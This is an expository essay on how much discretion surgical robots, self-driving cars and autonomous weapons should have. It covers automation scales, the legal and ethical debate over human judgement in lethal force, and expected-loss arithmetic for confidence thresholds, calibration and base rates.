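# Human override and machine discretion in surgical robots, self-driving vehicles and military systems

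## What it means for a machine to act on its own perception

Surgical robots, self-driving vehicles and some weapons can sense their surroundings, classify what they find and act on the result without waiting for a person. A mistake in any of these fields can kill, so a regulator, hospital, manufacturer or military commander has to settle how much the machine may decide alone. Machine discretion is the range of choices left to the machine after it has applied every rule and instruction that binds it. Human override occurs when a person stops, replaces or reverses an action the machine has already chosen.

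In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University had a robot called SRT-H carry out part of a gallbladder removal on a pig cadaver, as Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reported. The 17 tasks required the robot to find certain ducts and arteries, grip them, place clips and cut with scissors. It had learned the procedure from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, according to The Robot Report. The robot cut whichever tissue its software had identified as the right one.

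On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives the date and place. According to Waymo, as reported in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, the system detected a pedestrian immediately, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries.

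Air defence systems have acted on their own perception for decades. A radar follows an approaching object and builds a track, a running estimate of the object's position and heading. Software labels the track hostile, and the battery fires while an operator watches. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) told a United Nations meeting that at least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could operate this way, because rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in too many numbers for human operators to handle.

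### From sensing to acting

All of these machines run through the same loop. Cameras, radar or an endoscope first produce raw measurements. Software then classifies part of those measurements as, for example, a pedestrian, a bile duct or an enemy missile, usually with a confidence score. It predicts how the labelled thing will move or deform, then chooses among the actions open to the machine. The machine's action changes the scene, and the loop starts again. Military writers use a similar loop called OODA (observe, orient, decide, act). Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a machine's autonomy can vary from one stage of that loop to the next.

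An early error in how a machine interprets its surroundings carries through to its actions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigates the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car that Uber had fitted with a developmental driving system hit her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the findings, so sensing worked. But the software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times, and did not predict that she would cross the car's lane. The investigators noted that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". If the software does not predict a crossing, it has no basis for braking.

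A person can enter the loop at several points. Someone can set the plan, destination or area of operation before the machine starts, check the label after it classifies something, or approve its chosen action before it carries it out. During the action, a person may still be able to stop it. The machine can also run alone until its software detects a situation it cannot handle and alerts a person. Firlej and Taeihagh describe two weapons that involve people at opposite ends of this process. People pick the target for a precision-guided munition, which then moves and triggers by itself. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets with motion detectors, but a person fires it.

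Surgical engineers divide the work slightly differently, into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* takes this list from IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment. In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) divide the four functions between the surgeon and a proposed robot assistant. The robot would work out instrument movements, keep track of the tissue and carry out small manoeuvres. The surgeon would select the task and could stop the robot at any time. The robot would still have a little discretion over selection, because it could choose among low-level options within limits that people had approved beforehand.

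Machines also vary in how much of their control loop depends on perception. *SurgAM* (2026), a paper on mapping the tissue regions a robot can act on, notes that even state-of-the-art surgical systems often track markers or align the anatomy with a preoperative plan. Such a robot tracks positions but has little representation of what the tissue is, and an unexpected deformation can disrupt its operation.

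### Discretion, supervision, override and external rules

External rules are limits on a machine's behaviour that someone else has set in advance, such as traffic law, rules of engagement or a forbidden zone around an organ. They rule out some options, and discretion is the choice among those that remain. Under a 25 mph speed limit, a driverless car's software still has to choose whether to pass a row of parked cars at 17 mph or at 12.

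Supervision is an ongoing arrangement between a person and a machine. Under *approval*, the person must agree before the machine acts; under *veto*, the person may stop an action; under *assistance on request*, the machine requests the person's help. An override is a single event, so a surgeon may supervise a robot for an hour and never override it, or override it twice.

Machines can also override people. Paul Scharre, in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, mentions military aircraft whose collision-avoidance system takes over when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. In surgery, "virtual fixtures" keep an instrument out of a region even if the surgeon pushes toward it. A virtual fixture thus enforces an external rule by overriding a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, hold that the surgeon must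 also be able to override this correction.

Discretion differs from autonomy, which in Scharre's simplest sense is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. A machine can have a great deal of autonomy but almost no discretion, as in the bone milling for a joint implant that *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) describes. Before any cutting, the surgeon validates a plan that sets the shape of the cavity and registers the anatomy by matching the plan to the patient's actual bone. The robot then removes the bone in a programmed sequence, under supervision but without anyone holding the tool.

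In *ArthroCut* (2026), a research system for cutting bone in knee replacements, a learned policy instead generates the cutting movements from several streams of data and can adapt them during the operation. A surgeon watching either robot might find her own job much the same, but the learned policy determines things during surgery that the milling plan fixed in advance.

### The scales in use

The scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It classifies systems mainly by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. The other criteria are who performs the fallback, the response when the system can no longer continue, and whether the system has operating limits,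 which the standard calls its operational design domain.

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots because medicine lacked the definitions that already existed for cars. Military discussion mostly uses three phrases. As CNAS defines them, a person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for a human action, "on the loop" if it goes ahead but the person can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the person cannot intervene.

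The table arranges all three by what the person does.

| The person's part | Driving (SAE International) | Medical robots (Yang and colleagues) | Weapons (CNAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the task, perhaps with help | Level 0, no driving automation. Level 1, driver assistance: the system handles steering or speed, not both | Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands. Level 1, robot assistance: it guides or constrains movements under continuous human control | No separate term |
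| Must choose or agree before the machine continues | No level | Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot generates strategies; a person selects or approves one | In the loop |
| Watches and can intervene | Level 2, partial automation: the system handles steering and speed; the driver watches the road | Level 2, task autonomy: the robot performs a task that a person starts. Level 4, high autonomy: it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | On the loop |
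| Need not watch, but must respond to a call | Level 3, conditional automation | No level | No separate term |
| Has no required part during operation | Level 4, high automation: within operating limits. Level 5, full automation: wherever a typical driver could manage | Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation | Out of the loop (the person cannot intervene) |

The same level of automation means different things for cars and surgical robots. A Level 3 car drives itself and asks its user to take over when necessary, while a Level 3 surgical robot proposes a strategy and waits for a doctor to choose. The rules for disengaging also vary between levels. A Level 3 car's system must disengage at once when its user asks, but the standard allows a Level 4 system to delay after a passenger's request. The term "in the loop" also covers several kinds of human control. Amoroso and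 Tamburrini adapt a five-step scale from Noel Sharkey that distinguishes between a person who picks the target, one who chooses from a program's suggestions, and one who only approves the program's pick.

### What a level leaves out

An automation level describes who performs a task, not how many choices the task contains or how hard they are. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have been Level 4 for decades. Barriers keep everything else off the track, so the shuttle's software has almost nothing to classify. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder perceptual task, despite its lower level.

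A car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking is Level 0, because the standard counts only systems that drive on a sustained basis. Yet when the system brakes, it acts on its own classification of what is ahead, without anyone's consent.

Bone-milling robots have been rated at three different levels of autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini put ROBODOC, an early machine of this type, at Level 2. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 robots in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and put the TSolution One at Level 3, because its software also designs a plan for the individual patient. Gumbs and colleagues call autonomous milling a "level-4 action on tissue", because the machine does the cutting instead of the surgeon's hand. The three groups use somewhat different scales, and drafting a plan is a real addition to what the robot does. But once a surgeon has approved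 the plan, the robot has almost no discretion during the cut in any of these cases. Gumbs and colleagues also place the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name", although it is allowed to act on the patient only in very narrow ways.

Two machines can be correctly rated at the same level and still need different supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini rate both ROBODOC and STAR, an experimental robot that sutures intestine, at Level 2. ROBODOC works on rigid bone, but STAR works on soft tissue that shifts with breathing and blood flow, so they argue that STAR's supervisor has to watch more closely.

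The car standard should not be blamed for this, since its levels are names for divisions of labour and SAE International denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2. Manufacturers assign the levels by design intent, and no test can establish them. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, under the standard, the person who must take over. The levels are therefore useful for telling users what their job is, but they are poor evidence that users are doing it and no evidence about the machine's judgement. Scharre makes a similar point by comparing a toaster with a landmine. Both are simple mechanisms with no human in the loop after activation, and the difference that matters is the task they perform. Lee and colleagues likewise concede that risk depends on the procedure.

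### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh focus on what people are supposed to do rather than on the word "autonomy". They compared US policy on weapons and vehicles, using public documents from 2012 to 2018. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By contrast, the Department of Transportation's guidance, AV 3.0, no longer assumed that a driver is human or that a human is aboard.

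They found two kinds of control behind both policies. *Direct control* means that a person can run the machine continuously or override it while it operates, either on site or remotely. *Indirect control* means that people have grounds to trust the design: testing, software verification, legal review, data recorders and, so far mostly in theory, ethical rules that developers write in advance for unavoidable accidents.

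The contrast between the departments is smaller in the details. The Pentagon's directive let officials waive both the testing requirements and the operator's ability to intervene in cases of "urgent military operational need", which left legal review as the only requirement that always applied. Some US states were stricter than the federal guidance. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over; California accepted a remote operator with a two-way link; Florida required no human driver in the vehicle. No rule required a minimum "vision test" of whether a car correctly identifies pedestrians, signs and other vehicles, which was a serious gap in indirect control of machines that act on their own perception.

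The comparison covers written rules, not practice. The authors had no access to classified rules of engagement, and the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023. They use "in the loop" to mean constant physical control, which is narrower than the usual military sense. They also stretch the word "control" a long way by counting an ethical code as human control, even though the system both acts and intervenes. SAE International avoids the word when describing how driver and system divide their roles, because its legal, technical and popular meanings differ too much.

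Firlej and Taeihagh compare two imaginary weapons that show why the distinction is still worth keeping. In both cases, people define the mission and the weapon chooses the specific target. Nobody can then override Weapon A. Weapon B's operator can veto its choice but has very little time to do so. Firlej and Taeihagh leave open whether Weapon B is under human control and ask under what conditions a person can actually intervene. A veto that no one could use in time adds nothing to safety, so anyone approving Weapon B with such a veto needs the same evidence about its design as for Weapon A. Even an operator with enough time may not exercise judgement. A US delegation to the weapons talks conceded that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little or no judgement.

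## Deciding which choices the machine may make

A hospital that lets a robot "remove a gallbladder" hands over many separate choices at once, and some are much safer to hand over than others. One can find these choices by following the control loop from sensing to acting and listing every point where the machine could do one thing or another. The list should include choices that nobody programmed as choices. For example, the software in Uber's test car had no step for considering whether a person might jaywalk, so its designers had in effect answered that question in advance.

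The next step is to sort the listed choices by what would settle a disagreement between two competent people. If a closer look would settle it, the choice is a question of fact. If they would need a measurement and a cutoff, it is a question of degree. If they would still disagree after agreeing on every fact and measurement, it is a question of value.

### Three tasks taken apart

| Task | Fact | Degree | Value |
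|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder | Is this the cystic duct or the main bile duct? | Is the view clear enough to see where the duct leads? | Should the operation go on when inflammation hides the anatomy? |
| Turn across a cyclist's path | Is she slowing down to let the car go? | Is the gap large enough? | How much risk to her is a shorter wait worth? |
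| Attack a tank in a town | Is it an enemy tank? Are the people near it civilians? | How many civilians would the blast probably kill? | Is that toll excessive for the military gain? |

The columns overlap. A car can measure a gap of four seconds, but someone has to decide how often a near miss is tolerable before four seconds can count as "large enough". Most questions of degree involve both a measurement that a machine can make and a cutoff that depends on a value judgment.

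Military systems show most clearly the difference between calculating harm and judging whether it is excessive. Under the rule of proportionality in the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Militaries already estimate the harm by a set procedure that uses the weapon's precision, its blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, have no doubt that a machine could do this calculation. But the calculation does not determine whether the harm is excessive, because that also depends on the military advantage. An attack on a command post that would kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and the weapon's sensors do not measure that advantage.

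Questions of fact can also be hard, because some concern people's intentions. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes having the right of way but waiting for a cyclist who approaches fast and avoids his eye. If she looks at him and slows down, he may go ahead. He also mentions the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver turns left just as the light goes green, if the oncoming driver allows it. Software would have to distinguish this custom from bad driving and tell whom the other driver is letting through, which are both questions of fact. It would also have to judge whether someone is abusing the custom, which is partly a question of value.

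In war, the law makes some of these facts decisive. Attackers must spare anyone who is defenceless because of wounds or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and they must do everything feasible to check (Brehm, 2019, *Targeting people*). According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that computers lack the human-level judgement to tell lawful from unlawful targets. This objection is about accuracy, so better machines could in principle overcome it.

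Designers sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two gun systems that defend ships at close range, fire at objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits operators set. Schraagen notes that they will also destroy a friendly target within those limits. Their software never checks whether the object is hostile. That may be acceptable for a last-resort defence at sea but would be terrible near an airport. The list of choices should therefore record what the software checks alongside what people want to know.

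### Must someone judge at the time?

Sorting the choices shows which ones raise value questions, but not when a person has to answer them. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that in war a person must answer them at the time force is used. They use "discretion" as administrative lawyers do, to mean that an official weighs the particular case and is free to depart from her own policy. A machine may have a hundred options and still lack discretion in this sense.

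Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, laid out the argument for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. It has five steps:

1. Modern war is largely an exercise of state power over individuals. Advanced militaries mostly fight armed groups in places where no accountable government protects civilians, so the attacker decides those civilians' fate much as an administration would.
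2. Officials with such power must consider each case in its own circumstances, including the rights of the people affected. Lieblich reads this duty into the "constant care" for civilians that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions demands.
3. An official with that duty may not commit herself to an answer in advance. In an attack, the duty lasts until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger.
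4. A machine that runs on preset algorithms cannot reconsider them. It lacks metacognition, the ability to examine its own reasoning, so all the weighing took place earlier, when people wrote the program.
5. Anyone who lets such a machine make the final decision to kill has therefore bound discretion in advance. That is arbitrary, even when the immediate results are good.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the ban on advance commitment. First, a person deserves the respect of having someone consider her specific case. Second, decisions are better without such commitments, because nobody can foresee every situation and good administration depends on constant adjustment.

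Nobody can call back a bullet either, but Lieblich argues that almost nothing changes while a bullet or shell is in the air, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours. This argument is weaker for long-range missiles. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, and people can arrive at a target during a flight that long. Lieblich is at least consistent about landmines, which he suggests may be indiscriminate because they bind discretion.

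His reply to engineers is less convincing. They might program the weapon to freeze whenever a situation becomes too complex, and he objects that recognising complexity already takes discretion. But a crude rule such as "stop if anything the size of a person is within 200 metres" requires no deliberation. Such a rule is feasible, though it would make the weapon stop far too often for some commanders.

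Lieblich also argues that either the commander cannot foresee what the weapon will do, or the weapon is too simple to satisfy the law. But a simple weapon can satisfy the law in simple surroundings. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and a critic of these weapons, told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard. Lieblich answers that such battlefields are now rare, and that even there someone must judge whether an enemy soldier is out of the fight.

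Lieblich acknowledges that the step about metacognition holds only as long as machines lack that ability. A machine that could revise its plan well in unforeseen circumstances would remove much of the worry about the quality of decisions. The demand for respect would remain, and it needs a separate defence.

### The dignity argument

Heyns assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would obey the law and save lives on average, and asked whether letting them kill would still be wrong. In his view, a human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, and a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and cannot die. If he is right, no level of accuracy makes it acceptable to delegate that decision to a machine, and the objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a version focused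 on the victim, who loses any chance of appealing to a human attacker's sense of shared humanity.

The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the machine decides nothing. On this view, it carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so the human who chose the class of targets has decided to kill. Heller cites Lieblich and Benvenisti in support, because they also hold that people determined the machine's "inner deliberation" beforehand. They disagree with Heller about whether a human decision to attack a *class* of targets is enough when no one has considered the individual.

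The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2018 that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which armoured vehicle it will hit, where or when, so she may not be applying her intent to each attack. Heller replies that militaries have fought this way for decades. A helicopter fires the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, at a sonar contact, and the torpedo then homes in on any submarine within range. Barrage fire is aimed at an area rather than at particular people. If the Red Cross's objection is sound, it also applies to these older practices. The examples do not show that those practices were right, however, and a torpedo hunting submarines is unlikely to endanger civilians.

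Heller also argues that the human alternative is idealised, since very few soldiers in a firefight contemplate the value of the life they are about to take. Most simply want to survive. He is probably right about firefights, but Heyns was worried about losing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". An operator who watches a building for an hour, for example, has time to think that a soldier in a firefight lacks.

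### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how soldiers behave, drawing on a US Army Surgeon General's survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants were owed dignity and respect, and very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat them.

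A machine need not be angry or afraid, and it does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin adds that it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", he argues, which is the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He believes this tendency contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers might also record and report abuses.

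The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but it contains no evidence about machines. It also defined mistreatment as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and a better targeting system would do little to prevent either. Not fearing for one's life is a real advantage, but the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft has it too, and a human still makes the decision. Arkin worries, however, that distance produces its own "numbed killing".

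Arkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called his own prototype, which his group had tested only in simulation, "baby-steps". He said target discrimination and the recognition of wounded or surrendering people were among the unsolved problems. He expected success only in narrow situations, alongside human soldiers, and "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. But he thought there might be a moral duty to use the machines if they came to obey the law better than soldiers.

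Arkin therefore denies the claim that machines cannot comply with the law, and with it Lieblich's claim that judgement at the time produces better decisions. He does not refute Heyns's premise that a human must bear the burden of each death, but he gives it no weight against the lives saved.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than humans do. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so a great deal depends on people choosing not to fire when they lawfully could. A perfectly obedient machine might kill everyone the law allows it to kill. Its programmers could set stricter limits than the law does, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect them to, but this would secure only the kinds of restraint that someone had thought of beforehand.

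### Judgement exercised earlier

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines will not make good value judgements in the foreseeable future, but argue that they do not need to, because people can make those judgements in advance. A programmer might set the maximum number of civilian casualties that the weapon may cause to destroy a tank. They suggest that a limit of one would generally be reasonable in an intense conflict. The weapon then only has to compare its estimate with that limit and break off the attack if the estimate is higher. The commander makes the decisive judgement when she sends the weapon into a particular area, knowing what it can do and what values its programmers have built into it. If she considers one civilian casualty too many at that stage of the war, she does not launch it.

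In a 2015 post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, Rebecca Crootof likewise held that proportionality is for the commander who authorises an attack to judge, not the soldier who carries it out. A reply on the same blog disputed that this works for truly autonomous systems. Current practice gives Crootof's view some support. Schraagen points out that choosing a target can involve hundreds of people over months, and that drone pilots in Afghanistan did not designate the targets.

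All of this contradicts the third step of Lieblich's argument, that the weighing must continue until the trigger is pulled. Lieblich replies that he objects precisely to moving the judgement earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher partly concede the point when they say that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after a human last programmed it. For example, a commander may rely on a study of when civilians visit a street, and the civilians may then change their habits.

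The Geneva Academy takes a position between the two. It asks people to limit every attack in space and time so that they can notice changes and adjust. This seems the most workable proposal, because it replaces a dispute about principle with an estimate of how long a particular judgement stays valid. That might be days for an empty stretch of sea but could be minutes for a market street.

### Surgery and the road

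The first step of Lieblich's argument fails for surgery, because a surgeon is not a state imposing force on a stranger and the patient has agreed to the procedure. Heyns also set robotic surgery apart, since surgical robots do not make the decision to kill. Advance decisions are less troubling in surgery too, because they can concern a known individual. A surgeon who approves a milling plan for one patient's bone has considered that patient's case, which Lieblich says a weapon's programmer cannot do.

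The worry about the quality of decisions does apply to surgery, because soft tissue moves and inflammation can hide structures that looked clear on a scan. Consent matters too. A patient who agrees to have her gallbladder removed also agrees to let a particular surgeon judge what to do if the operation goes badly, and she cannot be consulted again under anaesthetic. A hospital that hands that judgement to a robot has changed what she consented to, even if the robot is better at it. The hospital can remedy this by telling her beforehand and asking for her consent, but no one can do the same for a civilian near a tank.

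Road traffic is a mixed case because passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians and cyclists, who can be killed in a collision, never agreed to the risk. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving addressed the most extreme value question, which is how a car may choose whom to harm. As summarised by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission's rules put human life before property and forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. A car therefore may not choose to hit an old man to spare a young one, though it may still slow down near a school because children run into the road.

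The commission allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of casualties. An interviewer for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* asked how this fitted with a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that forbids shooting down a hijacked airliner even to save more people. A commission member answered that the airliner holds real, identifiable people, while the car's programmers do not know who the victims will be and do not classify them in advance.

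Lieblich would find this reasoning odd, because he objects to predetermined rules for taking no account of the individual, while the commission accepts one because it does not single anyone out. The two views can be reconciled by considering whom each rule serves. A rule that reduces road casualties lowers the risk for all road users, including anyone later harmed when a vehicle follows it. A civilian in a war zone may benefit from stricter limits on an enemy weapon, but the attacker sets those limits for its own military purposes and the civilian has no say in them.

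### Four questions for each choice

Except where the dignity argument applies, questions of fact should go to whoever answers them more reliably. For value questions and cutoffs, the arguments above suggest a test that a hospital, regulator or commander can apply to each choice on the list:

1. **Who bears the risk?** The people who benefit from the machine may not be the people it can injure.
2. **Did they agree to it?** Agreement has to cover who does the judging, not just the procedure or the ride.
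3. **Can the harm be undone?** A robot can release a duct it has gripped by mistake, but it cannot uncut one.
4. **Could a person have made the choice beforehand?** If so, a person should make it, and the machine can apply it for as long as the circumstances stay close to what that person had in mind.

A choice can fairly easily be left to the machine if the people at risk have agreed or the harm is reversible. Otherwise, a person should make it, in advance if the situation is foreseeable and at the time if it is not.

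When the car turns across the cyclist's path, the cyclist could die and has not agreed to that risk. But people can settle the minimum gap beforehand, so a regulator or manufacturer should set it and leave the car to measure the actual gap. In the gallbladder operation, the patient has agreed to rely on the surgeon's judgement, a cut is permanent, and nobody can plan for everything that inflammation may hide. The robot could grip and hold tissue on its own, while the surgeon decides whether to go on cutting. In the tank example, nearby civilians could be killed and have not agreed to that risk. A commander can set the acceptable civilian toll in advance only for the battle she expects, so if the battle changes, someone has to decide again or the weapon has to break off the attack.

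## Deciding how sure the machine must be before it acts alone

A surgeon may let a robot clip the cystic duct, and a commander may let a battery fire at incoming missiles, but either machine could misidentify what is in front of it. Someone has to set an acting threshold, the level of confidence above which the machine may act without a person's approval. The right threshold depends on how much harm the possible mistakes would do and whether a person is available to consult, so it could be 98% in one situation and 83% in another.

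### Three costs and two thresholds

The machine can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means acting on something that is not there or is something else, such as clipping the main bile duct because the software labelled it the cystic duct. A miss means failing to act on something that is there. Asking a person prevents many of these mistakes, but it delays the work, and people sometimes give the wrong answer.

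Suppose that a false alarm costs 100, a miss costs 20 and asking costs 2. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If *p* is the probability that the thing is really there, the machine's three options have these average costs:

- Acting costs (1 − *p*) × 100, because it is a mistake only when the thing is absent.
- Refraining costs *p* × 20, because it is a mistake only when the thing is present.
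- Asking costs 2, whatever *p* is.

The machine should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Acting is better than asking when (1 − *p*) × 100 is less than 2, so *p* must be above 98%. Refraining is better than asking when *p* × 20 is less than 2, so *p* must be below 10%. Between 10% and 98%, the machine should ask. At 60%, for example, the expected loss is 40 for acting, 12 for refraining and 2 for asking.

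The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. In its simplest form, both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The system then answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between. The answer is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, so a confidence score has to be accurate near the thresholds but can be rough elsewhere.

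Weighing false alarms, misses and requests for human help against one another requires value judgements, and the burdens fall on different people. In surgery, the patient suffers from the false alarms and misses, while the hospital pays for most of the surgeon's time. A hospital that sets all three weights has a reason to exaggerate the cost of asking the surgeon, which would lower the threshold for acting and let the robot do more alone.

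For a car that has to brake for pedestrians, the balance of harms is reversed, because a needless slowdown usually does much less harm than hitting someone. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a camera's detections. The user states how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is ten, the software should keep any detection with a probability of at least 1 in 11, or about 9%. A car that waited for 98% confidence before slowing down for a possible child would be dangerous.

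### When there is no time to ask

Lack of time to ask a person is enough to enlarge the machine's discretion, even if the machine gets no better at recognising anything. If it cannot ask and the other two costs stay the same, acting is better than refraining when (1 − *p*) × 100 is less than *p* × 20, that is, when *p* is above 100/120, or about 83%. The threshold for acting therefore falls from 98% to 83%, and the machine has to decide every case between 10% and 98% that it used to hand to a person.

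This partly supports the usual argument for automatic air defence, that missiles arrive too fast for anyone to consult an operator. If asking is impossible, 83% is the best threshold for these losses. But the calculation does not show that the resulting risk is acceptable. At 85% confidence, acting leads to an average loss of 15, compared with 2 for asking. Anyone who designs a system that cannot ask a person should take that difference into account, especially if the time pressure is avoidable, as it is when a car could slow down.

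Time usually runs out gradually. If delay raises the penalty for asking a human from 2 to 10, the machine should act when it is more than 90% confident, refrain when it is less than 50% confident, and ask in between. At a penalty of about 16.7, the two thresholds meet at 83%, and asking is no longer worthwhile at any level of confidence.

An unreliable supervisor, like a shortage of time, is a reason to give the machine more discretion. Suppose the penalty of 2 for asking consists of 1 for the delay and 1 for the person's occasional errors. If the person is tired and the penalty for errors rises to 5, the total becomes 6, so the machine should act alone above 94% and refrain below 30%. This calculation is correct but incomplete, because a hospital with a tired surgeon has better remedies than trusting the robot more.

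### Looking for something rare

The threshold applies to the probability that the thing is there, which can be very different from the detector's accuracy. For example, a detector might raise an alarm in 99% of cases where the thing is present (its sensitivity) and in 1% of cases where it is absent. If the thing is present in one of every 1,000 cases, the probability that it is there when the alarm sounds is about 9%.

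Out of 100,000 cases, 100 contain what the detector is meant to find, and it finds 99 of them. It also raises false alarms in 999 of the other 99,900 cases, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. With the invented costs above, the machine should not act on such an alarm or even alert a person to it, because 9% is below the lower threshold of 10%.

The same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms if what it looks for were present in half of all cases. A weapon's alarms may therefore be reliable during a heavy missile attack and mostly wrong on a quiet day with many friendly aircraft in the sky. Patriot batteries showed this danger in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft. An approval that cites the detector's accuracy is incomplete unless it also includes a figure for how common the target will be.

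If the detector's errors are independent, a second alarm about the same object raises the probability from 9% to about 91%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. But a camera may take thirty pictures a second, and a shadow that resembles a person in one picture will probably resemble a person in the next. If the second alarm would repeat any mistake in the first, the probability stays at 9%.

Adding more sensors has the same weakness when the same conditions disturb them all, as heavy snow can disturb both a camera and a laser scanner. A sensor that fails for different reasons is a better addition. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2020) explains that computer vision in surgery has trouble with reflections and with organs that look very similar. It describes newer methods in which a robot presses on the tissue and uses force sensors to locate a tumour.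 A reflection that misleads every frame of a video would not change the force readings.

### Whether 90% means 90%

All of these calculations assume that the confidence score is a true probability. A well-calibrated system is right in 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence, but many systems are not well calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object.

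*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for two systems that detect road users and obstacles in city traffic. One used six cameras and the other used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The researchers sorted the detections into 25 groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that were correct. Before any correction, the gap averaged 8.6 percentage points for the camera system and 15.5 for the lidar system.

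Engineers can reduce this gap without retraining the detector. They run it on examples with known answers and fit a curve that converts its confidence scores to observed accuracy. Using a separate curve for each type of object reduced the gap to 3.0 points for the cameras and 1.9 for the lidar.

The correction works less well when conditions differ from the examples used to fit it. Beemelmanns and colleagues degraded the sensor data in ten ways, at three levels of severity, to imitate problems such as snow. With the curves fitted on clean data, the gap grew to 7.4 points for the cameras and 7.1 for the lidar. Their own method also adjusts the confidence according to how closely each detected object resembles the training examples, but it reduced the gaps only to 7.2 and 6.9. It helped more when they trained and corrected a camera system in Boston and tested it in Singapore, reducing the gap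 from 5.1 points to 3.6.

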